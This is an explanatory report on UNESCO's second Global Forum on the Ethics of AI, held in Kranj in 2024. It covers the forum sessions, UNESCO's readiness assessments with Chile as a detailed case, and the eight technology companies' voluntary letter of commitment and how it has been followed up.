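# UNESCO's Second Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, Kranj 2024

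## What was the Kranj forum, and what was discussed there?

The second Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence took place on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Brdo Congress Centre near Kranj, Slovenia, under the title "Changing the Landscape of AI Governance". Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation organised it under the patronage of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. More than 600 people from almost 70 countries attended, according to *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary on the Slovenian government's website. Ministers, regulators, company executives, academics and campaigners discussed how to carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states had adopted in November 2021.

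### The Recommendation and its legal force

UNESCO cannot pass laws, but it can write standards. Some of these are conventions, which bind the states that ratify them. The 2021 text is a recommendation, not a treaty, and no court enforces it. According to the Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments*, states are still "politically and morally obliged" to implement recommendations. In UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, recommends that governments apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", by passing laws or taking other steps that fit their constitutions. A government that does little can expect some embarrassment at worst. All 193 member states of the time adopted the text, and it is hard to imagine that many agreeing to something enforceable.

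The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these more concrete, among them proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The Recommendation then lists many actions for governments in each of eleven policy areas, from data and education to labour and health. Much of this is so general that few governments could object to it, but a few provisions are more specific. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, humans should as a rule keep life-and-death decisions for themselves, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. The Recommendation does not settle on a single definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology. This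 proved useful when ChatGPT appeared a year later.

The text also provides for two tools. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and consultation process for judging how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. The Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) is a method for checking a single AI system against the Recommendation's values and principles. Assessors should look for effects on human rights, workers and the environment, and should bring in outside reviewers. If a system might endanger human rights, its makers should test it broadly before releasing it.

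Both tools were on the agenda of the first Global Forum, a one-day meeting that the Czech Presidency of the Council of the European Union hosted in Prague on 13 December 2022. It was the first international ministerial meeting after the adoption of the Recommendation, according to GoodAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a post by an AI company whose chief executive spoke there. One expert roundtable dealt with the RAM and another with the EIA. At the EIA roundtable, Nayat Sánchez-Pi, who heads the research centre Inria Chile, argued that ethical evaluation has to run through the whole process of building a machine-learning system and that a separate check at the end is not enough. She also said the evaluation tools should be built into the open-source software that ordinary developers already use. Under the Recommendation, states and companies are already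 supposed to monitor every phase of a system's life. The Prague forum launched the attempt to put the Recommendation into practice, and fourteen months later governments came to Kranj to report how that was going.

### The first day

Countries reported on their progress in two panels on the morning of 5 February. UNESCO had promised reports from all 194 member states in its announcement of the event, which ITEdgeNews reprinted as *UNESCO's Global Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, but fifteen countries spoke on the panels. Vilas Dhar, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, moderated the first, with Senegal, Chile, Vietnam, Jamaica, Oman, the United States, Estonia, Greece and Mexico. Antonio Zappulla, chief executive of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, moderated the second, with Gabon, Uruguay, the Dominican Republic, Lithuania, Romania, the Maldives and Mexico again.

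GOV.SI's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*, the host's report on the day, includes some advice on how a government should organise itself. Dana Morris Dixon, from the office of Jamaica's prime minister, said that three members of her country's working group on AI were under 30. Romania had put an AI adviser in the prime minister's office and let private companies consult the adviser too, so that the government would learn sooner what people needed. Seth Center, the US deputy envoy for critical and emerging technologies, recommended the attitude of basketball players, who have little time and must keep moving, react and learn as they go. Nele Leosk, Estonia's ambassador-at-large for digital affairs, wanted everyone to know how others use their data and to consent before anyone re-uses it. Her advice is hard to combine with Center's, because asking for consent takes time.

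The afternoon began with a short presentation of the Observatory, UNESCO's planned website for country reports and research, before the official opening. Luka Mesec, Slovenia's deputy prime minister, said that AI had arrived almost overnight but that people could still decide how to deal with it. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General, argued that without urgent global cooperation countries would be passive observers of the change. Le Priol (2024) reported in *La Croix International* that she also said acting was not up to governments alone. She used this point to introduce the letter that eight companies signed with UNESCO alongside the forum. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, spoke by video.

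Marija Pejčinović Burić, Secretary General of the Council of Europe, gave the most legally focused speech. The Council is separate from the European Union and larger, with 46 member states, and it exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Pejčinović Burić (2024) began with the Council's existing non-binding instruments. These included an ethical charter for AI in the courts and guidelines on information technology in elections, which cover voter registration and the publication of results. She said that AI might make judgments more consistent, but that bias or error in a system puts at risk the right to a fair trial, which all 46 states have guaranteed under the European Convention on Human Rights.

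She then said that negotiations on a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law were at an advanced stage, and that she expected states to be able to sign it that spring. Unlike the Recommendation, the treaty would legally bind the states that ratified it. She said all the Council's members were negotiating it, together with the European Union and eleven other partners: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. She called it "made in Europe, but open to the world", and hoped that countries on other continents would ratify it.

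She presented this as complementary to UNESCO's work, and in a sense it was. UNESCO's text had the support of nearly every country but was not binding on any of them. The Council of Europe was offering binding obligations to a much smaller group, and none of the partners she named was African. Countries such as Senegal and Gabon, which had both spoken that morning, had helped to adopt UNESCO's text, not the Council of Europe's.

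On 2 February, three days before the forum opened, the 27 member states of the European Union agreed to the text of the AI Act after hard bargaining over the balance between innovation and safety, as Le Priol noted. The Act would soon be binding law in Slovenia, the host country, while the standard the delegates were discussing was voluntary.

Three more sessions filled the rest of the day. Aida Kamišalić Latifić, a state secretary at the host ministry, moderated a ministerial session on regional approaches to the ethical governance of AI. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, argued for a regional approach in an interview just after the forum, published in UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers* (2024). She said that many people have no access to digital tools at all, and that countries need regional and international cooperation if those people are to benefit.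 As an example of ethical use, she described a model built by Chile's social benefits agency to predict which people are least likely to claim the benefits they are entitled to. The agency then sends staff to visit them. Irakli Khodeli, who ran UNESCO's AI ethics unit, said in the same interview that talks on governance must include countries of the global south, not only those where the technology companies operate.

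Ministers and ambassadors also heard from Björn Ulvaeus, the president of CISAC, which represents authors' and composers' societies. Ulvaeus expected AI to produce great art and new jobs, provided it served human creators and did not replace them. He wanted governments to write their laws accordingly.

Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, moderated the session on regulation and the path towards harmonised global rules. Fadi Daou of Globethics, an ethics organisation in Geneva, argued that AI governance focuses too much on rules and risk management, and should mainly be about setting a strategy and funding inclusive innovation. He invited others to help secure investment for projects that use AI to narrow gaps within and between societies, according to Globethics' *Presenting Inclusive AI for a Better Future at UNESCO Global Forum* (2024). Daou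 has a point about poorer countries, where good laws alone don't provide computers. His point is weaker as a case against regulation, since a country can want both regulation and investment, and the Recommendation contains both.

The day's last topic was good practice in using AI to protect the environment. Half of the Recommendation's chapter on the environment covers such uses, and its suggestions include detecting pollutants, predicting climate-related problems and managing natural resources. Under the other half, governments and companies should measure and reduce the damage that AI itself does through its energy consumption, its carbon footprint and the mining of raw materials for its hardware.

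### The second day

Igor Papič, Slovenia's minister of higher education, science and innovation, opened the second day by objecting to the term "artificial intelligence". He preferred "virtual intelligence", and thought that people should discuss the ethics of those who use the technology instead of the ethics of AI. In the panel on inclusive AI that followed, Mariagrazia Squicciarini of UNESCO asked what the international community could do about the unequal distribution of resources and the large sums that private companies earn from collecting data.

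GOV.SI's *Artificial Intelligence is not a digital Aristotle* (2024) reports three speakers' views on how states should respond to the power of large technology companies. Renata Vicentini Mielli, from Brazil's science ministry, wanted states to invest in data centres. She argued that the large digital platforms had sped up the concentration of wealth, and that a state can limit private power if it keeps sovereignty over its data on health, education, research and security. Inma Martinez of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body, said that companies had been gathering data without regulation for more than twenty years. Universities cannot compete with them, so she wanted public money to help universities and research institutes build AI too. Matjaž Gruden of the Council of Europe said that states have long known how to limit monopolies and could apply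 the same principles here, as long as they also kept educating their citizens.

Zeng Yi, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that hardly anybody uses AI to reduce poverty, end hunger or protect water, the areas where people need help most, because there is little profit in it. He also proposed that each country develop its own generative AI, from its own data and in its own language, much as UNESCO treats each culture's heritage as unique yet part of a common heritage. He thought a chatbot could help people find material about Aristotle, but could not be a digital Aristotle or replace a traditional culture.

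Mielli's and Zeng's proposals would both cost money, and the countries with most to fear from the concentration of AI tend to have the least money. Speakers also disagreed about who should control data. Mielli wanted sovereignty for the state, while Leosk had asked for individual consent the day before. The host minister, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, said in her closing remarks that data belong to people, not to governments or companies. The Recommendation does not decide between these positions. Under it, states may regulate the data that people generate within their territory or send through it, and individuals keep rights over their personal data, including access and erasure. A health ministry that wants to pool patient records in a national data centre would still have to choose between state control and individual consent.

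The next debate was titled "do we need to re-engineer the system?" Huub Jansen, of the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, a supervisory body, said that everyone wants fair and trustworthy AI but no one knows how to achieve it. The Netherlands had formed a working group of the competent authorities, which was learning mostly by doing. Samo Zorc, who coordinated the preparation of Slovenia's national AI programme, compared the moment with the arrival of the web thirty years earlier and called for "agile" policy-making, meaning quick steps and frequent correction. He added that no country can be completely independent any more, which is a fair reply to the morning's enthusiasm for national data and national models.

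GOV.SI's *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge* covers the afternoon's five panels. On the first, Telefónica, Microsoft, Mastercard, LG and others described their own practices, after Ramos had urged businesses to work together on a common framework for governing AI. Mary Snapp, a Microsoft vice-president, told UN News that the industry had perhaps not dealt with the problems of social media soon enough, and that AI was a chance to act earlier.

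The panel on courts noted that governments and companies worldwide are already deploying AI systems, while only some jurisdictions are preparing rules for them. Judges will therefore have to decide cases under existing human rights law, and they need training to do so. The panellists also saw a use for AI inside the courts, in administration and in making justice more accessible.

On gender, Stojmenova Duh argued that a system built on data collected mainly on men discriminates against a large part of the population, so nobody can call it inclusive. Jana Javornik of the University of Leeds traced the problem further back, to inequalities between the people who create AI. Elena Estavillo, of Mexico's telecommunications regulator, concluded that systems need fixing, not women. These claims are compatible, but better data would address Stojmenova Duh's concern and leave much of Javornik's unresolved.

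A panel on digital platforms discussed where UNESCO's guidelines for governing these platforms overlap with AI regulation. It focused on gender-based violence, media and information literacy, and elections. UNESCO was to use the results in its plan for implementing the guidelines.

The final panel, "All hands on deck", was about civil society. Participants agreed that AI is too important and complex for a few parties to decide on, and described how civil society groups supply evidence and policy advice for the readiness assessments. Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, an Indian non-governmental organisation, was more combative, speaking about global economic injustice, the influence of the largest technology companies and the need to "decolonize" frontier technology. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman was more cheerful. In IE University's *Theodore Lechterman shares his views about the future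 of AI governance*, he calls AI ethics a success story, in which academic worries are now on the public agenda everywhere. He added that policy-makers should still return to academia occasionally for new criticism.

Stojmenova Duh held bilateral meetings outside the sessions with the Dutch, Chilean and Gabonese ministers, the president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy and an official of the US National Security Council, among others.

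### Was there a declaration?

The forum appears to have adopted no declaration or other text negotiated between states, and so to have created no new obligations for governments. UNESCO had announced no such text beforehand, and the Slovenian government mentions none in its account of the closing session, where Ramos called the forum a catalyst for action. *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a UNESCO news release from the following October, mentions none either. In it, UNESCO names as a primary outcome "the emphasis on reinforcing national regulatory frameworks and institutions", in line with the Recommendation and the emerging EU rules. This emphasis does not bind governments, and it concerns national law even though one session had been about harmonised global rules.

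The two-day forum produced two documents, neither of them from governments: the companies' letter and a statement by Women4Ethical AI, a UNESCO network of experts. The statement called for more cooperation on gender-inclusive AI, as UNESCO (2024) reported two weeks later.

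## How ready were countries to apply the Recommendation?

Of the fifteen countries that reported during the two panels at Kranj, only Chile had clearly finished a readiness assessment and published the results. Its assessment took most of a year. Some of the other countries were still working on theirs, and some speakers described their countries' AI policies instead.

### How an assessment works

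Under UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the manual for the RAM, UNESCO chooses countries after consulting its regional offices, or governments volunteer. UNESCO then seeks senior politicians' backing, so that government agencies cooperate, and sets up a national team. Ideally the team includes UNESCO staff, officials from several ministries, academics, and people from civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support. If money is short, one consultant may handle several countries.

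The main instrument is a questionnaire of sixteen pages. Its questions fall under five headings, which UNESCO calls dimensions: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Many of the questions are about policy. Does the national AI strategy come with a budget? Does the government tell people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services? Other questions call for numbers, such as the gender gap in internet use or the distance to the nearest data centre. A few are eccentric. The team should report how many Kaggle grandmasters, the top-ranked competitors on a data-science website, the country has per head of population. (Chile has one grandmaster in all.)

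Nearly every question about a law or policy has a follow-up about whether anyone has assessed if it works. This is probably the most useful question in the manual, because a government can answer many of the others well just by producing documents.

The process also includes a national consultation, where experts and interest groups set out their priorities and worries, as UNESCO (2025) explained in a submission to the UN's commission on science and technology. A wider group discusses the draft report at a final workshop, where UNESCO also presents the EIA, its tool for checking individual AI systems. UNESCO then publishes the report on its Observatory, with a roadmap of the institutions and policies the country should build or improve. Governments can request another assessment later to track their progress.

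The RAM gives no overall score. According to UNESCO, the aim is "not to rank countries against each other". The questionnaire draws on other organisations' rankings, for example on open data, and UNESCO hopes countries will compare themselves on particular topics. But the RAM cannot show that Uruguay is readier overall than Gabon. This probably makes governments more willing to take part, but it also makes their progress harder to measure.

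### What countries reported at Kranj

Chile had finished its report by the time of the Kranj forum. Chile was part of a four-country project with Brazil, Morocco and Senegal, and its report was the first to appear, according to UNESCO. Uruguay and the Dominican Republic were also preparing reports. *RAM Methodology*, an article on the Latin American AI Index website (indicelatam.cl) from some time after May 2024, described these as due "in the coming months".

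The readiness of the other countries is harder to judge. According to the host government's account, all the panellists outlined their country's readiness, but the remarks it reports from Jamaica, the United States, Estonia and Romania concern working groups, attitudes, data consent and a prime minister's adviser, not assessment results. These remarks may still have been useful to other governments, since a country can have good policies without completing UNESCO's questionnaire.

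GOV.SI said that around 50 countries, including Slovenia, were taking part in the RAM and that another 150 would join in the near future. UNESCO had only 194 members, so GOV.SI presumably meant that all the remaining members would join. Even that was far too hopeful, since UNESCO's count had reached only a little over 70 by November 2025.

### Chile's assessment

UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) is the best evidence of what the RAM could reveal at the time of the forum. UNESCO contracted Foresight, a Chilean consultancy, which worked closely with the science ministry. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funded the work. Ministries supplied information for the questionnaire and sat on a joint committee that first met in August 2023.

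In June and July 2023, more than 200 people attended meetings in six regions of Chile, and over 100 experts joined online. They imagined good and bad versions of the country in 2050, then worked backwards to what it should do now. Each region had its own theme, such as the future of work in Antofagasta, in the mining north, and the environment in Magallanes, in the far south.

The questionnaire produced a mixed picture:

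| Dimension | Some of the findings for Chile |
|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | A national AI policy since 2021, with 185 initiatives; a data protection law from 1999; no duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Social and cultural | High-speed fixed internet access of 69.5% in urban areas and 10.1% in rural areas (2022); 63% of people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products |
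| Scientific and educational | Research and development spending of 0.34% of GDP (2020), among the lowest in the OECD; six AI patents |
| Economic | AI talent concentration of 0.93% among men and 0.43% among women; no figure for the share of job adverts that require AI skills |
| Technological and infrastructural | At least 3G mobile coverage for 98% of the population; 15 data centres, 11 of them in Santiago |

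Chile was therefore well connected, at least in its cities, but short of research money. Its national AI policy had a budget of about $32 million over ten years, or roughly $3 million a year for 185 initiatives.

Chile's laws were a more serious problem. Congress had passed four of the sixty amendments its members had proposed to the 1999 data protection act. The act had weak penalties, too many exceptions for sensitive data and too few limits on what public bodies could do with personal information. No single authority enforced it. Chile also had no law on how the government should buy AI systems, and none that gave people redress if such a system harmed them.

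The follow-up question about whether policies work often had no answer. The government had not evaluated its plan to close the digital divide, its policy on gender equality in science or its new guide to buying AI systems. It had evaluated a programme that gave laptops to pupils, and the budget office found no evidence that the laptops improved marks, attendance or even the use of technology for studying.

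Chilean experts named nine obstacles to good AI policy, including slow law-making, a lack of money, gaps in officials' knowledge, and ministries that struggled to agree on priorities. They also said the four-year presidential term makes it hard to sustain a long-term policy. UNESCO, however, praised Chile for keeping its AI policy through a change of government in 2022.

The report ends with twenty recommendations, ten of them marked as priorities, and generally assigns each a responsible body and a deadline. UNESCO wanted Congress to pass new data protection and cybersecurity laws urgently, and the government to set up a specialised body to oversee AI. It also recommended ethical rules for public purchasing and "sandboxes", in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision. Other proposals covered better statistics, retraining for workers, AI strategies for municipalities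 and a working group on AI and culture.

### What Chile did with the report

On 2 May 2024, three months after Kranj, Chile launched an updated national AI policy and announced an AI bill. UNESCO (2024) presented both as the result of its recommendations. Aisén Etcheverry, the science minister, said the update had specifically incorporated the results of the RAM. Some of the recommendations were for Congress to carry out, so indicelatam.cl's report that the new policy took up all of them can't be literally true.

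The RAM probably influenced the policy, but it did not cause the update. The ministry already wanted to revise its policy, and Foresight Consulting (2024), the consultants' list of lessons from the project, calls the RAM "a complementary exercise in this endeavor".

In its 2025 submission, UNESCO listed further steps that Chile had taken "after conducting the RAM". Chile passed a framework law on cybersecurity and created an agency to enforce it. Officials were also working on a technical standard for open data, a strategy for managing public data and a relaunch of the national data portal. All of these already appear in the 2023 report as work in progress. The cybersecurity bill was then in its second stage in Congress, officials were drafting the standard and the strategy, and the relaunch was due in 2023. UNESCO's support may have sped up some of this work, but Chile would probably have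 done most of it anyway.

Chile's AI bill is a better test of the country's readiness, and the record there is poor. Gabriel Boric's government did not get the bill through Congress before José Antonio Kast succeeded him as president. The bill would follow the European Union's example by sorting AI systems into four levels of risk, with more duties for riskier systems, and banning practices such as social scoring. A new authority could audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to about $1.4 million.

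Ximena Lincolao, Kast's science minister, considered the bill incoherent and too close to European law, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She planned to replace the whole text with one that drew on the approaches of the United States and Singapore and encouraged investment. A Senate committee waited for the new text, then unanimously approved the existing bill in principle without it in November 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*. The government filed its version on 4 December. It would let companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation and leave penalties to other laws, according to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026).

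Three years after the assessment, Chile has no AI law, and its government wants a much lighter one than the bill UNESCO welcomed. The experts who had worried about the four-year presidential term were right. The gaps they found also remain. El Mostrador's November 2026 column *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* notes that Chile has rules on data and cybersecurity, but still has no common rules that require anyone to evaluate and audit high-risk systems or to tell people when a system influences a public decision.

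### The spread since 2024

Counts of countries using the RAM should be read with some care, because starting an assessment is much easier than finishing one. When UNESCO launched Chile's report, it said it was already working with more than 50 countries. GOV.SI reported around 50 countries in February 2024, and indicelatam.cl gave the same figure later that year, including 14 in Latin America. In November 2025 UNESCO reported that the RAM was under way in over 70 countries.

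All these figures include countries that had only begun their assessments. UNESCO's submission contains no total for completed or published assessments, although it mentions a planned synthesis of the completed ones and "insights from 28 RAM assessments in African countries", which UNESCO used to advise the African Union.

The pace of readiness assessments has depended largely on donors. The McGovern Foundation has paid for assessments in 15 countries and Japan for 24, and the European Commission is supporting work in 18. If no country appears twice, these three donors account for 57 of the 70 or so countries. The European project also covers pilots of the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA).

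UNESCO and the Indian government launched India's AI readiness assessment report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026, after eighteen months of consultations with more than 600 people. India has about 16% of the world's AI talent and has filed more than 86,000 AI-related patents since 2010, according to *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The assessors still called for stronger legal frameworks, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to stop AI from widening social inequalities.

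Cambodia has much less to coordinate, but responsibility there was also scattered across institutions, according to the OECD's summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). The country had no final national AI strategy and was still drafting laws on data protection and cybersecurity. Research spending was low, many schools lacked digital equipment, and there was too little data to assess the economic dimension properly. However, Cambodian researchers were building datasets in Khmer, and nearly everyone had electricity.

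UNESCO has also listed the obstacles that recur across countries:

- **Data governance:** Many countries have no clear rules for sharing and managing data, which holds back AI policy in areas such as health and the environment.
- **Exclusion:** Datasets and research teams often leave out women, rural people and speakers of local languages. In Senegal, farming tools that developers had trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work well in the countryside.
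- **Skills:** In South Africa 15% of the population had basic computer skills, against a global average of roughly 44%.
- **Research money:** Indonesia spends 0.2% of GDP on research and development, and will need nine million more technology workers by 2030.
- **Infrastructure:** In Kenya 44% of people in urban areas had internet connections, but only 17% in rural areas. Most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

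Most of these are ordinary development problems that governments knew about long before anyone assessed their readiness for AI. They still matter for the Recommendation, because a state without trained staff or decent data can't supervise AI systems well. But the government of a poor country learns little about the ethics of AI from a finding that it needs more research funding and better internet access.

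### Weaknesses of the method

An assessment depends on the cooperation of the government being assessed, whose officials also sit on the national team. Foresight Consulting, which ran the process in Chile, observed that countries may be reluctant to take part if they expect to do badly on some indicators. The firm got little time or insight from busy officials when it approached them one by one, but in a group, with no mention of an evaluation, each was eager to talk about their ministry's work on AI. One of its seven lessons is that policymakers like to share how they use AI "even if they are not". The firm also warned that people who come to public consultations are usually self-selected and may not represent society.

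Foresight's remedy for reluctance was to align the RAM with what the government already wants. This worked in Chile, but an assessor who needs a ministry's goodwill has a reason to be gentle, and a government with no plans to improve its AI policy is unlikely to invite an assessment. The Chilean report was not especially gentle, and lists eight defects in the data protection law. However, a bill to replace that law was close to passing, so the criticism probably upset few people.

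Old data are another weakness. Chile's figures for household internet access dated from 2017. Its reported spending on research in natural science and engineering (0.35% of GDP) was higher than its spending on all research (0.34%) because one figure was from 2015 and the other from 2020. The questionnaire is also out of date. UNESCO launched it two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and none of the indicators mentions generative AI.

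UNESCO partly addresses this by letting governments update figures, substitute local data or repeat the assessment. It is also using part of the McGovern money to refine the method. These measures help little if a country's statisticians never collected the data, as with job adverts in Chile and most economic data in Cambodia.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Chile's national AI centre counted 458 Chilean publications on AI in 2022, while the OECD counted 1,383 using the same underlying database, so a country could triple its figure by changing its source. Although UNESCO never meant to rank countries, it promised in the manual that the RAM would provide "comparative information for countries to learn from each other", which requires figures that measure the same thing in every country.

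The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs its own AI Landscape Assessments. It had completed 26 by July 2026 and had ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). Like UNESCO's assessments, these give no ranking or total score. It is not obvious from outside how the two agencies divide the work, and UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) even opens with UNESCO's Recommendation. Two agencies may reach more countries than one, but answering similar questions twice would burden a small ministry.

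UNDP argues that readiness assessments can no longer treat AI as something still to come, because governments often acquire it through ordinary purchasing, suppliers' platforms and individual programmes before they have a strategy. Assessments should look for the risks and dependencies that are already building up. Chile's experience supports this view, as more than 100 of its public services were already introducing AI when the government launched its new policy in May 2024, according to UNESCO. The rules for auditing high-risk systems are still a bill.

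## What did the eight companies commit to, and has it been kept?

Eight organisations promised at Kranj to work with UNESCO on ethical AI, and at least six of them have done so. They also agreed that companies must check their AI systems for harm, but it is much harder to tell whether the eight do this, because nobody outside the companies is responsible for finding out.

### The signatories

Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, Salesforce sells software for managing customers, and Lenovo Group makes computers. Mastercard runs a payment network, and Telefónica is one of the world's largest telephone operators. LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of South Korea's LG Group, develops its own language models. INNIT is a food-technology company in Silicon Valley. GSMA is a trade association rather than an ordinary company. It lobbies for mobile network operators, and its signature presumably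 does not bind its members.

Microsoft was the only one of the largest American AI developers to sign. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic did not. Telephone companies and payment networks use AI on a very large scale, so their conduct matters too, but they have little say in how the leading developers train and test their models.

Most reports, including Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024), date the signing to Monday 5 February, but the Slovenian Press Agency's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024) dates it to Tuesday 6 February. Azoulay announced the companies' statement at the opening event, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Participates in UNESCO AI Ethics Forum*. The companies may have held a ceremony the next day, when their own panel took place.

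### What the letter contains

The only specific promise in the two-page letter of commitment is the one in its title, "to collaborate with UNESCO". The fullest account is *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics*, by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian media-freedom group.

The companies begin by saying they expect AI to help with productivity, growth and the UN's development goals. They also acknowledge that, without safeguards, it could widen inequality, discriminate by gender or race, spread disinformation and hate speech, help fraudsters and hackers, violate privacy, undermine copyright and erode democratic norms. They then welcome the values and principles of the Recommendation.

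The companies agree that everyone who designs, develops, buys, sells or uses AI, including governments, universities and civil society groups, has a duty to respect human rights. This is reasonable, but a shared duty can make it harder to say who is at fault. If a bank buys a biased system for credit decisions, the bank and the developer can each blame the other.

The letter also covers due diligence, a company's work to find, prevent, reduce and remedy the harm that its activities may cause. The signatories call this "an ethical minimum which must be upheld", but add that the measures should be in line with domestic legislation. This could mean that companies should obey local law while doing more than it requires, or that they keep their promise by doing only what the law requires. On the second reading, the letter adds nothing in countries with strict laws and very little in countries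 with weak ones, where a voluntary promise would be most useful.

The passage on testing is the most technically sensible part. The companies consider ex-ante assessment, which tests a system before release, essential but insufficient. Developers keep updating and fine-tuning their models after release, and users find new uses for them, so a system that passed its tests may later behave differently. Ex-post assessment is therefore needed to look for risks after release. However, the companies write only that they are "conscious of the need to establish and maintain" such assessments, which is weaker than promising to carry them out. They do not specify what the tests should cover, who should run them or whether anyone should publish the results.

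Finally, the companies accept responsibility for ensuring that their products meet safety standards and comply with UNESCO's essential principles, and they commit to collaborating with UNESCO. Neither Media Rights Agenda's account nor UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, contains a deadline, reporting duty or penalty. A signatory that did nothing would break its commitments, but nobody could fine it, and UNESCO might not notice.

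### Two of UNESCO's claims

The agreement is not legally binding, although according to the press release it "compels" the companies to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights. UN News' *World News in Brief* went further and reported that it compels them to guarantee human rights fully, which no company could do. Azoulay was more accurate when she said that UNESCO had obtained "the same concrete commitment" from companies as from its member states, since the states' commitment is also voluntary.

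UNESCO also claimed that companies had never before engaged with the United Nations in this area. UNESCO's own history contradicts this, because three of the eight signatories already had agreements with it about the same Recommendation:

- **Telefónica:** On 25 May 2022, Telefónica (2022) announced a letter of intent with UNESCO to promote and implement the Recommendation. Gabriela Ramos ratified it for UNESCO.
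- **GSMA:** The association signed a partnership with UNESCO at an event in Mexico City. Ramos and Giusti (2023), in *Unlocking the power of ethical AI in sustainable development*, described plans for joint research, training for policymakers and the spread of UNESCO's assessment tools in Latin America.
- **LG AI Research:** The laboratory signed its own partnership with UNESCO in Seoul in November 2023, ten weeks before the forum, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *LG Partners with UNESCO to Collaborate on AI Ethics Implementation*.

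The press release even ends with a paragraph about UNESCO's existing council of companies. The claim may still be true if UNESCO meant only that no group of companies had signed a joint text on AI ethics with a UN body before.

### The Business Council

That council grew out of the 2022 letter of intent, in which Telefónica and UNESCO planned a business council for Ibero-America to follow up on the Recommendation. Large companies from the region were to identify good practices and build technical skills. By the Kranj forum, it had become the Business Council for Ethics of AI, co-chaired by Microsoft and Telefónica, with no regional limit on membership.

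UNESCO gave the Business Council three tasks: to strengthen companies' skills in AI ethics, to help design and implement the EIA, and to contribute to "intelligent regional regulations". The first is harmless, but the other two let companies help write the assessment for their own products and some of the rules. It makes sense to involve them because people who build AI systems know where the systems fail and which questions a developer can realistically answer, but they also have an interest in making the assessment easy to pass.

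Salesforce joined under an agreement ratified at the Kranj forum. UNESCO announced that the company had promised to share good practices, promote the Recommendation among other companies and conduct impact assessments. The promise to conduct impact assessments is more definite than anything in the joint letter. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company that had not signed the letter, joined later and described itself as the sixth member worldwide and the first from Australia.

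That count matches a November 2024 list in *Inteligencia artificial, una conversación social, no técnica* (González Alarcón, 2024), a presentation by a UNESCO official. Besides the two co-chairs, the members listed are Salesforce, Telstra, LG AI Research and Lenovo. The observers include GSMA and ALETI, a federation of information-technology associations. Mastercard and INNIT do not appear. The letter did not oblige them to join, but joining was the most obvious way to collaborate with UNESCO.

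The Business Council's public work has tended to focus on training. Several of its companies met in October 2024 at a ministerial summit in Montevideo to discuss gaps in AI skills. They agreed on a call for governments and companies to publicise training, provide mentors and connect newly trained people with jobs, according to Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*. A year later Microsoft sponsored "Modelo México", a UNESCO programme that trains Mexican companies to reduce AI risks from the design phase, according to Mexico Business News' *UNESCO, CANIETI, and Microsoft Launch "Modelo México"* (2025). These projects are useful, particularly for small firms that can't afford an ethics team, but they are much easier for a large company to support than an outside inspection of its own products.

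In 2026 Uruguay set up a national version of the council, the first in Latin America, according to Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council*. The country's chamber of information technologies leads it, with support from technology and telecommunications companies. That year the national council planned to bring ethical practices into business operations, strengthen technical skills and promote Uruguay as a regional model.

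### What the signatories did next

LG AI Research has published the most detailed evidence. In January 2024, just before the Kranj forum, it released its first accountability report, which compared its practices with the Recommendation, and promised to publish one every year. At the time, it ran a three-step risk review on selected projects, according to its *"Accountability Report on AI Ethics" Released*. Later that year, it introduced an ethical impact assessment for all its AI projects.

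The assessment has five stages. A project team describes the system and its general level of risk, identifies specific risks, and works out a remedy for each. It then gives each remedy a priority, a deadline and a person in charge. At the end of the project, someone checks whether the team carried them out.

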